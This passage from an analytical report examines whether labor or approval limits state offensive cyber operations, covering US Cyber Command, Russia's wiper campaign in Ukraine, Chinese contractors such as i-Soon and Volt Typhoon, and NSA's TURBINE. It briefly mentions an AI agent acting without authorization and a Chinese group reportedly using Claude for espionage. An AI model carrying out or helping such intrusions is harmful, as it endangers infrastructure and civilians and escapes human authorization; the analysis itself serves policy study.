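Public counts of operations under the two sets of rules differ dramatically but are hard to compare. According to C4ISRNET, a senior defense official told reporters in April 2019 that he could count the operations of the previous eight to ten years on "less than two fingers", and that the military had conducted "many more" since the previous August. A count of one or none seems impossible given Glowing Symphony and the task force's other work. Chesney suggests that the official may have counted the whole campaign against the Islamic State as one approval, or left out operations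 that supported an ongoing war.

Cyber Command carried out more than 6,000 successful operations in 2024, roughly 25 percent more than in 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says*. It carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, another 25 percent increase, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). These totals don't show how much the new rules increased offensive operations, because the command also defends military networks, and General Rudd, who gave the 2025 figure, did not explain what counts as a mission. Glowing Symphony alone contained many missions under one approval.

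### Is approval still the limit?

The early increase is better evidence than the later totals because the official reported it about eight months after the rules changed, which is less time than the military needs to train an operator from scratch. Most of the additional operations must therefore have used people already in the force. This suggests that the approval process had been limiting operations before 2018, although the force was also becoming more experienced, and some of the new activity was intelligence collection and preparation rather than attack.

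According to Sutton, the military still cannot meet its commanders' requests in 2026, even though approval has been eased. If approval had been the only limit, easing it should have let the military meet those requests until something else ran short. This suggests that a lack of people, tools or access now limits operations as well.

Sutton's complaint alone doesn't show a shortage of people, because a request waiting for a signature is also unmet. That inference also needs Rudd's separate statement that the force is too small for the threats it faces. The approval rules have also changed. In 2022 a member of Congress responded to reports that President Biden was changing the approval process (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022), and Rudd says the latest national cyber strategy gives the command further latitude.

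Demand has also grown. Two annual increases of 25 percent would raise output by about 56 percent, but the force could still fall further behind if requests doubled. Commanders may be requesting more operations because approval has become easier, since there was little point in requesting ones that the White House would almost never allow. A shortage of operators in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that the same shortage would have limited the much smaller program of 2016. The force probably does have too few people now for what its commanders want, even if approval is also slow for the most destructive operations.

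### What AI could do for approval

AI could shorten much of the preparation for a decision. It could draft the four documents in a strike package, compare them with earlier ones and send every agency the same questions at once. It could also check a long target list for outdated accounts, duplicates and servers that also hold civilian data. These checks would have saved work on Glowing Symphony, whose target list filled a sheet of paper three feet by seven. AI could also estimate side effects, for instance by tracing which other services depend on a server.

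But better estimates may not remove the need for approval. Cyber Command's planners expected no collateral effects from Glowing Symphony, and the operation still needed higher-level approval. Officials had to decide whether disrupting the group was worth losing a source of intelligence, whether to act on a server in an allied country, and whether to overrule an agency that objected. An AI system can set out the likely consequences of each choice, but a person has to answer to the president, Congress or an angry ally if the choice is wrong. Officials who wanted months of test missions from human operators would probably want them from AI agents too, at least at first.

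Capacity can also grow without any change in who must approve operations. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a program in which vetted private companies will carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. Two officials must approve every package of operations in writing, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*. If the companies use agents to prepare ten times as many packages, those two officials will have ten times as many to read. They could approve broader packages or delegate more of the reading, but then each action would get less scrutiny.

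An attacker who doesn't answer to a government skips the approval stage, as does an AI agent that acts without authorization. A criminal gang doesn't have to consult a foreign ministry or prove that it can avoid damaging hospital records on a shared server. If its technical work gets faster, it can therefore carry out more attacks, as long as it can find victims worth attacking.

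## Russia in Ukraine: attacks that peaked and then fell

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, aiming to subdue the whole country, and soon began bombing its cities. It therefore had much less reason to restrain its hackers than a government at peace would. Many Western experts expected major cyberattacks. *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr, 2023) cites a New York Times report that most early war games of an invasion began with overwhelming cyberattacks on Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid.

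Russia opened the war with an unusually large wave of destructive cyberattacks, but the number fell sharply within weeks, even as Russian forces treated civilians more and more brutally. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Bateman (2022) argues that capacity limited these attacks more than intent did.

### The first weeks

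About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, attacked a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. They overwrote data on modems, which cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. According to Kerr, the attack also affected more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

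Experts disagree about whether the attack helped Russia. Ukraine's military was a Viasat customer, and Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described a huge loss of communications. He later said the military used Viasat only as a backup and the attack had no military impact. Ukrainian commanders who defended Kyiv remembered losing contact with front-line soldiers, but they blamed jamming. Bateman thinks the loss of Viasat plausibly made these communication problems worse. That seems reasonable, since a backup matters most when the enemy is jamming everything else, and Ukraine had good reason to play down the damage.

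The GRU was also using malware known as wipers to delete data on Ukrainian computers. Microsoft, which helped defend Ukrainian networks, found that destructive attacks hit 22 organizations in the first week of the war. It detected about three attacks a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April until late June. It saw little or no wiping in August and September, then a small rise in October.

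Two other organizations found a similar pattern using different methods. The security company Mandiant counted five attacks in the first week and an average of fewer than one a week from then until October. Some of the first five may have hit several organizations. The CyberPeace Institute, which collects public reports of attacks on civilians, recorded a cluster of destructive attacks in the first weeks and none from April through October.

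Even one such attack a week would be remarkable in peacetime. The security company Talos listed only eight important wiper incidents worldwide from 2012 to 2018, whereas Russia had hit 48 Ukrainian organizations by late June 2022. But Microsoft reported that the attacks had limited effects on their victims' operations.

Russia also tried to disrupt industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as electrical substations. In April, defenders stopped a GRU attack on an electricity company. According to Zhora, the attack would have cut power to 1.5 to 2 million people. The power company DTEK reported another failed attack on July 1. Apart from attacks on Viasat and a few other internet providers, the significant destructive attacks known by late 2022 were a few dozen data deletions and these two failed attacks.

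### Capacity against restraint

Bateman rates the importance of 25 possible reasons why Russian cyber operations achieved so little. He gives high ratings to two that concern capacity: Russia's cyber forces were too small for a full-scale war, and they were slow to renew their tools after using them. He gives low ratings to two forms of restraint: sparing Ukrainian networks so that Russia could use them for its own communications or for spying, and sparing infrastructure it hoped to control after the war.

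His argument depends mainly on timing. If Russia had held back at first because it expected a quick victory, its attacks should have increased once that hope faded. Instead, they were most frequent around the invasion. Russia also bombed data centers and broadcast towers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to preserve communications. He uses similar reasoning against the theory that secrecy about the invasion left Russian hackers unprepared. They should have caught up as the war went on, but their attacks became fewer and cruder.

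The attacks on industrial control systems are a possible exception. They came only in April and July, after the first invasion plan had failed, which would fit Russia starting with some restraint and then dropping it. But preparations for both attacks seem to have begun by February, so Russia was at least developing the option from the start.

The timing argument works less well against other kinds of restraint. Russia may have feared that malware would spread into NATO countries, as the effects of the Viasat attack did. Kerr reports that Russian hackers adapted some older malware to stay inside Ukrainian networks, presumably to avoid escalation. She also describes the theory that Russia kept its most powerful capabilities in reserve, either as a deterrent or for later in the war. That could explain why the most damaging attacks never came, but not why Russia would hold back ordinary data-deletion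 attacks, which it had already used dozens of times.

Russia also used many of its hackers against other countries. Microsoft found that 64 percent of Russian activity against known targets from late February to June was aimed at organizations in Ukraine, and the rest at other countries. The GRU led the campaign in Ukraine, while the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, mostly worked on other targets. Russia needed to spy on Ukraine's allies and to obtain technology that sanctions had cut off. Bateman rates this division of effort as moderately important. Russia chose how to divide its hackers, but a state with plenty to spare would not have had to choose between Ukraine and other targets.

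He rates capacity, the resilience of Ukraine's networks and three kinds of foreign help as highly important, and intent as less so. He calls the Russian failure "overdetermined", meaning that reversing one or two of the causes would probably not have changed the result much.

### How attackers run out of tools

A destructive cyberattack is harder to repeat than an artillery strike because it tends to expose the access and malware it relied on. Once defenders know someone has been in the network, they look for the way in and close it. They also get a copy of the malware and can share what they learn with other potential victims. SWP, a foreign-policy research institute in Berlin, points out that a single software update or configuration change can make malware useless before anyone has used it. Developing, testing and deploying a replacement often takes weeks or months.

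Russia used eight to ten families of destructive malware in the first few months of the war. By comparison, researchers' lists of notable wipers used by anyone in the previous decade include six to 18. Microsoft found four new variants in the first week, but none between early April and late June. Mandiant saw no new destructive malware from May through October and noticed that Russian hackers had turned to quicker, cruder methods and were making more mistakes.

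A simple formula shows why a program that relies on a stockpile may peak early:

attacks possible by week T = attacks ready at the start + new attacks prepared per week × T

Suppose a program starts a war with 20 attacks ready and can prepare two more each week. It can carry out 22 in the first week but only two a week after that, even if nobody leaves and its commanders want more. After 17 weeks it will have carried out 54. These numbers are invented, but the total is close to Microsoft's count of 48 organizations by late June. If this explanation is right, the later, lower rate is a better measure of what Russia could sustain than the opening wave, which may have taken many months to prepare.

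If the stockpile was the problem, more operators would not have helped much. Russia would have needed more people to find ways into networks and build tools, or faster methods of doing both. The two capacity factors overlap, since a larger force with more developers would presumably renew its tools faster. Bateman also acknowledges that old malware can still work, so a decline in new malware doesn't necessarily mean less effective attacks.

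Later counts suggest that Russia was still slow to add new destructive malware. Microsoft had found eight destructive programs by late June 2022. By March 2023, according to Kerr, it had counted nine new wiper families and two new types of ransomware since the war began. The categories differ somewhat, but on these figures Russia added only about three tools in nine months.

### Other explanations for the decline

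Ukraine's defenses may explain the fall in attacks as much as Russia's shortages do. From 2015 to 2017, Russia twice cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine and released the NotPetya malware, but it carried out no comparably serious attack from 2018 until the invasion. In the meantime, Ukraine and its allies had invested heavily in security. One of the country's largest telecom companies increased its security staff by about two-thirds between 2015 and 2022. Ukraine's internet also had many owners and few single points of failure.

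After the invasion, Microsoft and other companies helped find intruders, Amazon and others moved government data to servers abroad, and Starlink provided satellite connections. Some of this help came too late to explain the fall in attacks in March. The move to foreign servers, for example, was still under way in July.

Better defense could also reduce the number of attacks that outsiders count. If defenders remove an intruder before he deletes anything, nobody records a destructive attack. They may also discover his tools sooner, so he runs out of working ones faster. Strong defense and slow replacement of tools therefore produce much the same decline, and they are hard to tell apart using public data.

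Poor coordination is another plausible cause. Sherman (2025), in *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, notes that Russia never created a proper central cyber command and that its hacking agencies compete more than they cooperate. In 2016 the GRU and the SVR both hacked the Democratic National Committee, and it is unclear whether either knew about the other. This duplication wastes skilled labor, so a better-organized state might do more with the same people. Sherman therefore recommends judging what Russian hackers can do separately from how well Russia used them in the war.

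Cyber and conventional forces also work at different speeds. An artillery unit can change targets within minutes, while hackers may need months to get into a network, and by then the front may have moved. SWP concludes that Russia coordinated the two badly, partly because its agencies were secretive and mistrusted each other. These problems are a better explanation for why the attacks did little to help the army than for why their number fell.

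Some Russian hackers may have gone back to spying. In the first four months of the war, Ukraine's cybersecurity agency counted 242 operations to gather information and 56 that disrupted or destroyed systems, plus 498 whose purpose was unclear. Hackers need to stay hidden in a network to keep spying on it, and wiping it gives them away, so the same access is hard to use for both.

Total activity seems to have declined much less than destructive attacks. According to SWP, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported more than 1,123 attacks in the first half-year of the war and had responded to more than 2,194 by January 2023. If both totals start at about the same time, the number of new attacks hardly fell in the second half of 2022, when destructive attacks were rare, so Russia evidently still had people who could hack. But incidents range from a crude phishing email to a long intrusion,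 so a steady number doesn't show that the same people could have kept up the opening wave of data-wiping attacks.

Russia may also have lost interest in cyberattacks because bombs worked better. By November 4, 2022, recent strikes on power supplies had left 4.5 million Ukrainians without electricity, according to President Zelensky, while the two known cyberattacks on electricity had failed. That possibility weakens the timing argument, which assumes that Russia wanted more cyberattacks as it became more brutal. Still, missile crews and hackers are different people, so firing more missiles didn't require the hackers to stop.

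### Did the campaign fail?

In April 2022, two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, argued that outsiders were underrating Russia's cyber operations, which they called its biggest military success of the war so far. They wrote that on February 24 alone, Russia deployed more destructive malware than all other cyber powers combined typically use in a year. They also rejected "shock and awe" as an unrealistic test, because no kind of weapon decides a war by itself. It was easier for cyber operations to rank as Russia's biggest success at that point, because the Russian army had just retreated from Kyiv.

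Kerr thinks the two sides are mostly answering different questions, so both can be right. Officials and security companies, who see the attacks and work to stop them, emphasize how much Russia did, while outside analysts emphasize how little it affected the war. She adds that the defenders have information outsiders lack, and she found no consensus even after a year and a half of fighting.

The amount of activity is better evidence of a limit on capacity than its effect is, but accounts of the amount also differ. In February 2023 Google reported an increase in destructive attacks on Ukrainian targets. A report for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that April described an unprecedented tempo of Russian operations. These claims are consistent with the decline that Microsoft and Mandiant measured, because Russia could be far more active than before the war and still be well below its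 peak. Companies that sell security also benefit from describing a formidable attacker. Still, the reports make it less likely that Russia was close to exhausting its capacity.

### Kyivstar and Poland

In December 2023, hackers disabled much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Some lost service for days. Ukraine's security service blamed Sandworm, the GRU unit behind the failed attack on Ukraine's power grid in April 2022, and said the hackers had been in Kyivstar's network since at least May 2023. The attack disrupted ordinary Ukrainians' lives more than any known data deletion in 2022.

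The Kyivstar attack is strong evidence that Russia could still do serious damage and that Ukraine's defenses still had gaps. It is compatible with slow renewal, because the hackers apparently needed months of access to prepare one very large attack. But they may have been ready much earlier and waited for orders, in which case the delay was a form of restraint.

In late December 2025, hackers reportedly attacked wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant in Poland. The attack caused no blackout, like Russia's failed attempts in Ukraine in 2022. If Russia was responsible, as Polish officials have said, it was willing to risk a destructive attack on energy sites in a NATO country. An earlier sign of this was the GRU's use of ransomware against transport and logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland in October 2022. Fear of escalation therefore seems a weaker explanation for the small number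 of attacks than it did in the first months of the war, at least for limited attacks.

Two prominent attacks two years apart are poor evidence of how many Russia could carry out in a month. Russia may be able to carry out only a few large, well-prepared attacks, or it may choose to use them sparingly.

### How many more attacks would have mattered?

Bateman writes that even doubling or tripling Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine might not have materially affected the war. Zhora says Russia had already tripled them from the prewar level. The figures for the first four months roughly indicate how large an increase might have mattered.

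Russia already aimed 64 percent of its hacking at Ukraine, so redirecting the rest there would have increased activity against Ukraine by a factor of about 1.6. The real gain would have been smaller, because hackers who were spying on Western governments would have lost time switching to Ukrainian targets.

If Russia had kept up its first-week pace of 22 organizations a week for 17 weeks, it would have attacked 374, about eight times the 48 that Microsoft counted. It averaged roughly 1.6 a week after the first week, so it would have needed to work about 14 times as fast to keep up the opening pace. Bateman thinks a campaign sustained at the opening pace could well have had strategic effects over time.

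Russia also carried out 3,654 missile strikes in those months, about 73 for every destructive cyberattack. The average missile strike probably did more for Russia than the average cyberattack, so even 73 times as many cyberattacks might not have had the same effect as the missiles.

| Hypothetical change, late February to late June 2022 | Destructive cyberattacks, relative to the actual number |
|---|---|
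| Russia redirects all its hacking to Ukraine | 1.6 times |
| Russia doubles or triples its attacks | 2 to 3 times |
| Russia keeps up the pace of the first week | 8 times |
| Russia carries out one cyberattack per missile strike | 73 times |

These multiples are crude, because one attack that stopped the railways during a battle could matter more than hundreds of deletions at government offices. But they suggest that a modest gain in labor would not have changed Russia's war. On the Google experts' estimates, an AI that eliminated the work of reconnaissance and weaponization would make an operation about 2.2 times as fast, and a gain of that size may not have mattered. By Amdahl's law, a 14-fold speed-up requires humans to do less than about 7 percent (1/14) of the work. AI agents would have to prepare access and tools as well as handle the live part of each attack, or the stockpile would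 still run out.

More attempts may not bring proportionally more damage either, because defenders respond. If Russia tripled its attempts but defenders cut the success rate from 30 percent to 10 percent, the number of successful attacks would not change. Defenders also gain from automation: Microsoft says its machine-learning tools stopped some attacks on Ukraine before humans knew about them. And faster hacking would not have stopped Russian commanders from ignoring good intelligence, or helped artillery units that were slow to act on what they learned.

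A state could also save its attacks for short bursts and rebuild between them. Bateman suggests that Russia may have done this when it paused in the summer of 2022 and resumed in October, around the time it intensified its missile strikes. If so, Russia planned part of the decline, but did so to cope with limited capacity. AI agents could make such bursts larger by finding ways into networks and preparing tools during the pauses.

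The alternative is to maintain a much larger force in peacetime. In 2022 US Cyber Command had 133 teams and planned to add 14, an increase of about 11 percent. Bateman believes its wartime needs would probably be many times greater than its peacetime needs. He notes that China probably has a larger military cyber force than Russia but much less experience with destructive attacks.

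## China: a large workforce and few destructive attacks

China has one of the largest state hacking programs in the world and constantly breaks into foreign networks. If destructive attacks were rare mainly because skilled hackers are rare, China should carry out more of them than almost any other state. China is on Smeets's list of seven states that have made destructive attacks, but DeSombre (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, wrote that nobody had yet attributed a major disruptive attack to it. Since then, American officials have found Chinese hackers in the networks of water and power companies, but the hackers have apparently not damaged anything.

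### Who does the hacking

China divides its cyber operations among the military, two ministries and a large private industry. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main spy agency, carries out most of the espionage. The Strategic Support Force, a branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was to carry out any cyberattacks on American military assets and infrastructure in a crisis or war. China broke it up in 2024 and created a separate Cyberspace Force. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, also hacks, often to watch dissidents.

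Both ministries hire private companies and freelancers. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) describes a freelancer, Yin KeCheng, who told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military" and hoped to earn enough from the stolen data to buy a car. Kozy (2022) told the same congressional commission that the MSS ignores crimes its contract hackers commit for profit as long as they also collect the intelligence it wants.

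The state has also worked to increase the supply of hackers. Chinese policymakers in the 2000s called them "the talented few", according to CyberScoop, but the government has since standardized cybersecurity courses, given students more practice and promoted hacking contests. DeSombre counted at least 15 civilian universities implicated in cyberattacks, espionage or illegal exports. A Chinese police bureau can therefore hire a hacker from a company, while US Cyber Command may have to wait years for a graduate.

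### The i-Soon files

In February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 570 internal files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor founded in Shanghai in 2010. The files are the best public evidence of what working for one of these companies is like. Recorded Future (2024) considers the leak almost certainly genuine, partly because two employees confirmed it to the Associated Press. China's foreign ministry said it was "not aware" of the case, according to Hotham and Teng (2024). In March 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers.

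i-Soon was fairly small. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* (2024) puts its staff at about 70. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, alleges that it sometimes had more than 100. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a report by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, quotes a company presentation that claims more than 70 people in the hacking teams alone. There were three "penetration teams", which broke into networks, plus a research team and a support team.

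With this staff, i-Soon worked for at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus, according to the indictment. It charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more if they wanted the contents analyzed. Its 2021 revenue was tens of millions of dollars. The company also trained police officers to hack and sold them software that automated parts of the work, so it was already trying to get more out of a limited supply of skilled hackers.

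Much of i-Soon's own hacking was crude. HarfangLab found that the company relied mostly on phishing, had trouble obtaining malware and apparently could not develop its own exploits, although prosecutors quote it as boasting of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal". Leaked staff lists show that most employees had vocational rather than university degrees. In 2017 i-Soon sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency but did not get into any of the inboxes. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes an employee who told his boss that they had hacked a university, wrongly believing it was on the client's list.

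Staff complained about long hours and poor pay, and BfV found that wages were low and stagnant. The company recruited through universities and hacking contests but still struggled to find qualified people.

Yet i-Soon got into a great many networks. According to the indictment, its victims included the foreign ministries of several Asian governments and a large American religious organization, where it broke into about 200 email accounts. HarfangLab concludes that the company's main problem was processing the data it stole rather than breaking in. Several of i-Soon's products used machine learning to sort stolen emails and documents, and HarfangLab argues that nobody builds such software unless they have more data than their analysts can read. This inference is reasonable, though a sales catalog is better evidence of what customers might buy than of what slowed the work.

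i-Soon sometimes hacked victims on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. It offered clients information about NATO's secretary general, but they weren't interested. This also suggests that the company had ordinary hackers to spare, even if it was short of good ones. Its output was limited partly by what the government wanted to buy.

### What the 50-to-1 claim counts

In April 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, told Congress that even if all the bureau's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber its cyber staff by at least 50 to 1. People have since quoted this ratio as a measure of Chinese power.

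Wray gave the 50-to-1 ratio while asking for more funding. Warminsky, in *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, reports that the FBI wanted 192 more positions for fighting cyberthreats. Wray repeated the ratio in a similar appeal in January 2024. Wray (2024), in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, gives the FBI's cyber staff as "over 1,000", which implies at least 50,000 Chinese hackers. He doesn't explain there how the FBI arrived at the ratio, or whether the count of hackers includes salespeople at contractors, part-time freelancers or soldiers who have never attacked a foreign network.

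The comparison is also odd because the FBI is a police force that investigates hacking, while most American government hackers work for the NSA and the military. The 61,000 people GAO counted in the Pentagon's cyber organizations outnumber the 50,000 Chinese hackers that Wray's figures imply. The ratio depends heavily on whom one counts, though this doesn't make the two countries equal.

A headcount is even weaker evidence of skill, because it gives the best hacker the same weight as any other. In response to Wray, Benincasa (2024) argues in *From World Champions to State Assets* that a small elite finds the software flaws that a much larger group of contracted hackers then uses. By his figures, one researcher, Yuki Chen, submitted roughly a quarter of the flaw reports Microsoft received from China between 2021 and 2023.

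China also reports a shortage of cybersecurity workers. DeSombre cites an official estimate of 1.4 million unfilled jobs, about three times the North American shortage at the time. But most cybersecurity jobs are defensive, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many people China has for attacks. DeSombre also thinks China's hacking was effective despite the shortage.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the Western name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that breaks into critical infrastructure, such as water, power and transport. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* is the main American assessment of the group, published in February 2024 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners. It concludes that the hackers were preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks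 in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. Axios' *Leaked documents detail inner-workings of China's vast hacking operations* (2024) notes that they had kept their access to some networks for years.

Wray ties the preparations to a possible invasion of Taiwan, when China would want to slow American help. He also says the group hides by using the administration tools already on a network, so its activity resembles ordinary maintenance and defenders have less malware to find. Staying unnoticed this way for years takes patience, and probably more skill than most of i-Soon's work.

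Public exposure has not ended the campaign. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* covers an early 2026 report by Dragos, an industrial security company, which found that Volt Typhoon kept attacking American utilities through 2025. Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, thinks some breaches will never be found, because large electricity companies can search for intruders but many water utilities probably never will. Dragos sells this kind of protection and so has a reason to sound alarmed, but American officials also say any count of the victims is probably too low. China denies involvement.

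Dragos also identified a group, which it calls Sylvanite, that breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. Dragos' *Electric Year in Review Threats and Defensive Priorities Slide Presentation* (2026) calls Sylvanite a "rapid exploitation broker". This division of labor lets the people who are good at staying hidden spend less time breaking into networks.

### Why the attacks have not come

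At least five hypotheses could explain why China has so much access but has done so little damage with it, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| China is saving its access for a war | Hackers pick targets with military value, stay hidden and replace access they lose |
| Fear of retaliation deters China | China attacks weak opponents but spares the United States |
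| China fears exposure | Hackers stop or slow down after a government names them |
| Hackers lack practice in causing physical effects | They delete data but rarely try to stop machinery, or fail when they try |
| China has too few specialists | Simple attacks are common and difficult ones are rare |

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that China is saving its access for a war. Investigators found Volt Typhoon in Guam and near other American military bases. SecurityWeek reports that the group collected data on the industrial control systems of the power utility LELWD, and such data is much more useful for sabotage than for ordinary spying. The explanation also matches what analysts know of Chinese strategy. Pusztaszeri and Harding, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, argue that the Communist Party fears a lost war could threaten its rule, so it wants superior information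 before it uses force. The evidence about intent is still indirect, because American agencies inferred the plan from the hackers' targets and behavior.

Deterrence probably matters too, but it does not explain everything. China has caused some minor disruption on American soil. According to the indictment, a police officer in Chengdu had i-Soon flood a New York newspaper's website with traffic in December 2016, which took it offline for a while. An attack that small was unlikely to provoke retaliation. But if fear of American retaliation were the only thing holding China back, one would expect serious attacks on countries that cannot retaliate, and few are publicly known. It is also hard to tell in peacetime whether China fears retaliation or is waiting for a war. The difference would show in a crisis, when a China that feared retaliation might still hold back.

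Fear of exposure is a weaker explanation for why China has carried out few destructive attacks. DeSombre argues that China no longer cares about being named, and some of its hackers kept using tools that researchers had linked to the PLA since 2013. After the White House drew attention to flaws in Microsoft Exchange that Chinese hackers were using, attacks from China increased sharply. Volt Typhoon hides carefully, but it carried on after the United States named it, so it seems to be protecting its access rather than China's reputation.

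China may well lack practice at destructive attacks, with which Bateman noted it has much less experience than Russia. In 2024 Dragos had not seen Volt Typhoon demonstrate an ability to disrupt or destroy industrial systems, according to Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*. By 2025, Dragos reported, the group was interacting directly with devices on the networks that run machinery and stealing sensor data. It could have been learning. It could also have practiced on copies of the machinery in China, as Stuxnet's makers did with centrifuges, and no outsider would know. American intelligence agencies have said that China can at least cause local, temporary disruptions.

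It is plausible that China is short of specialists. The contractor i-Soon couldn't find enough qualified people, and using a separate group like Sylvanite to break into networks makes sense if experts in industrial systems are too scarce to spend time on it. But dividing the work this way would be efficient even if experts were plentiful. i-Soon also mostly stole data, so its hiring problems are weak evidence of a shortage in the military units that would carry out a wartime attack.

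China evidently had the people to carry out many more simple destructive attacks, so neither a lack of practice nor a shortage of specialists can explain why it made so few. Deleting data takes much less expertise than damaging a power station, and Russia did it to 48 Ukrainian organizations in four months. Ground News' *FBI Says China's Hack-for-Hire System is 'Out of Control'* reports that a single Chinese campaign used flaws in Microsoft Exchange to compromise 12,700 organizations in the United States. If the hackers had wiped data at one in a hundred of them, they would have hit 127, more than twice Russia's total. Access to a mail server doesn't always let an intruder wipe the whole network, but it often allows considerable damage.

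Restraint explains the lack of simple attacks better than limited capacity does, but capacity may still limit difficult ones. Nobody outside China knows how many of Volt Typhoon's footholds China could use to cause power or water outages. Its first large-scale attempts could fail, as Russia's attacks on Ukrainian electricity companies did in 2022.

### What more labor would change

AI agents would probably expand China's espionage first, because China already wants more intelligence than its analysts can process. i-Soon was selling machine-learning tools for sorting stolen email by 2022. A model that can read, translate and summarize a whole inbox addresses the problem HarfangLab identified more directly than one that breaks into more inboxes. Agents can also break into inboxes, and the Chinese group behind GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage.

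They could also increase the access China holds in reserve. If hackers gain access to new sites at a steady rate, then in the long run:

sites held = new sites per month × average months before access is lost

Suppose a group breaks into five utilities a month and keeps access to each for 20 months. It will eventually have access to about 100 utilities at a time. If AI agents double the rate of new break-ins, that number will eventually rise to 200. Defenders can cancel the gain by finding intruders in 10 months instead of 20, perhaps with AI of their own. The agents might also cancel it themselves by making mistakes that get them caught sooner.

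As long as China's leaders don't want a destructive attack, there will be none, whether China has access to 100 sites or 200. If they change their minds, access to more sites would allow a larger first wave of attacks. If China then ran short of prepared attacks, as Russia seems to have done in Ukraine, the amount of access it had on the first day would matter a great deal. AI agents could also make more of that access usable if they learn to work with industrial systems.

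Leaders in Beijing don't make every decision. The contractor i-Soon chose some victims itself and hacked at least one by mistake, and a city police officer could order an attack on an American website. BfV describes an industry in which some actors seem to operate without control, and the FBI's Brett Leatherman has said that China's system of hackers for hire has "gotten out of control". Giving such contractors thousands of AI agents could cause damage that no leader decided on.

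AI agents may also affect China's decision whether to attack. An attack exposes the access it uses, and a government that needs years to replace that access has a good reason to save it for a war. If agents could rebuild it in a few weeks, China would lose less by using some of it in a smaller dispute, although it would still have to worry about retaliation.

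## TURBINE and NotPetya: automation before AI agents

Long before AI agents existed, governments found ways to hack more computers than their operators could handle. The NSA built TURBINE, a system for controlling its implants in groups, so that operators did not have to run each one by hand. The GRU released NotPetya, malware that copied itself from computer to computer without an operator.

### Human "drivers"

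The clearest statement that labor limited a leading program comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists. On a slide from an internal presentation, the NSA (2014) called scale one of the greatest challenges for its hacking, because human "drivers", the operators who controlled implants remotely, limited large-scale work. The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware*, the most detailed public account of TURBINE, dates the presentation to August 2009.

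The people who wrote the slide were promoting a system that would replace drivers, so they may have exaggerated the problem. But they were writing for colleagues who knew the work, so the slide is better evidence of a labor shortage than what Messer and Rudd told senators in 2026, at least for American espionage in 2009.

The NSA also complained that human operators tended to work within their own environment and overlook the bigger picture. Hiring more operators would not have solved that problem and might have made it worse.

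### What the rules were to decide

TURBINE relied on an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules written in advance. The expert system was meant to decide which tools each implant should get and how the implant should use them, and other software would carry out the decision on every implant in the group. Computerworld reported that the system needed little or no human input but followed preset rules, so it could presumably handle only situations somebody had foreseen.

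In an example from The Intercept, a user could ask TURBINE for everything about a particular application without having to know where it kept its files. According to another leaked NSA slide, *Automation*, TURBINE "liberates operators for higher-order tasks". Once someone had described an application to TURBINE, it could run the same job on every machine under its control.

Most of the saving would come from using the same rules on many machines. Suppose an operator needs an hour to collect certain files from one machine, and a specialist needs 100 hours to write rules that do it automatically. Doing the job by hand is quicker for 50 machines, but for 10,000 the rules replace 10,000 hours of work with 100, if the machines are similar enough for the same rules to work on all of them.

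People still had to choose the targets. TURBINE could react within a fraction of a second when a target appeared online, but it recognized targets by details such as email addresses, which someone had to supply. People also had to break into the difficult networks. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) reported that the NSA used elite operators against its most capable rivals. If the agency couldn't get in remotely, it sent people to plant hardware or alter software on site, often with the CIA's help. Analysts then had to read what the implants collected.

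### Plans and results

The NSA wanted TURBINE to increase the number of implants it could manage from hundreds to "potentially millions". The system was working "in some capacity" by July 2010, according to The Intercept, but no public document shows that it ever controlled millions of implants.

After The Intercept's report, NSA's *Statement in Response to Press Allegations* (2014) denied that the agency had infected millions of computers and said its operations had to be "as tailored as feasible". The Intercept (2014) replied that it had never claimed the NSA had infected that many, only that the agency was building a system that could. Both statements can be true, since the reported network was between 85,000 and 100,000 implants, and even the lower figure seems to have been a projection for the end of 2013.

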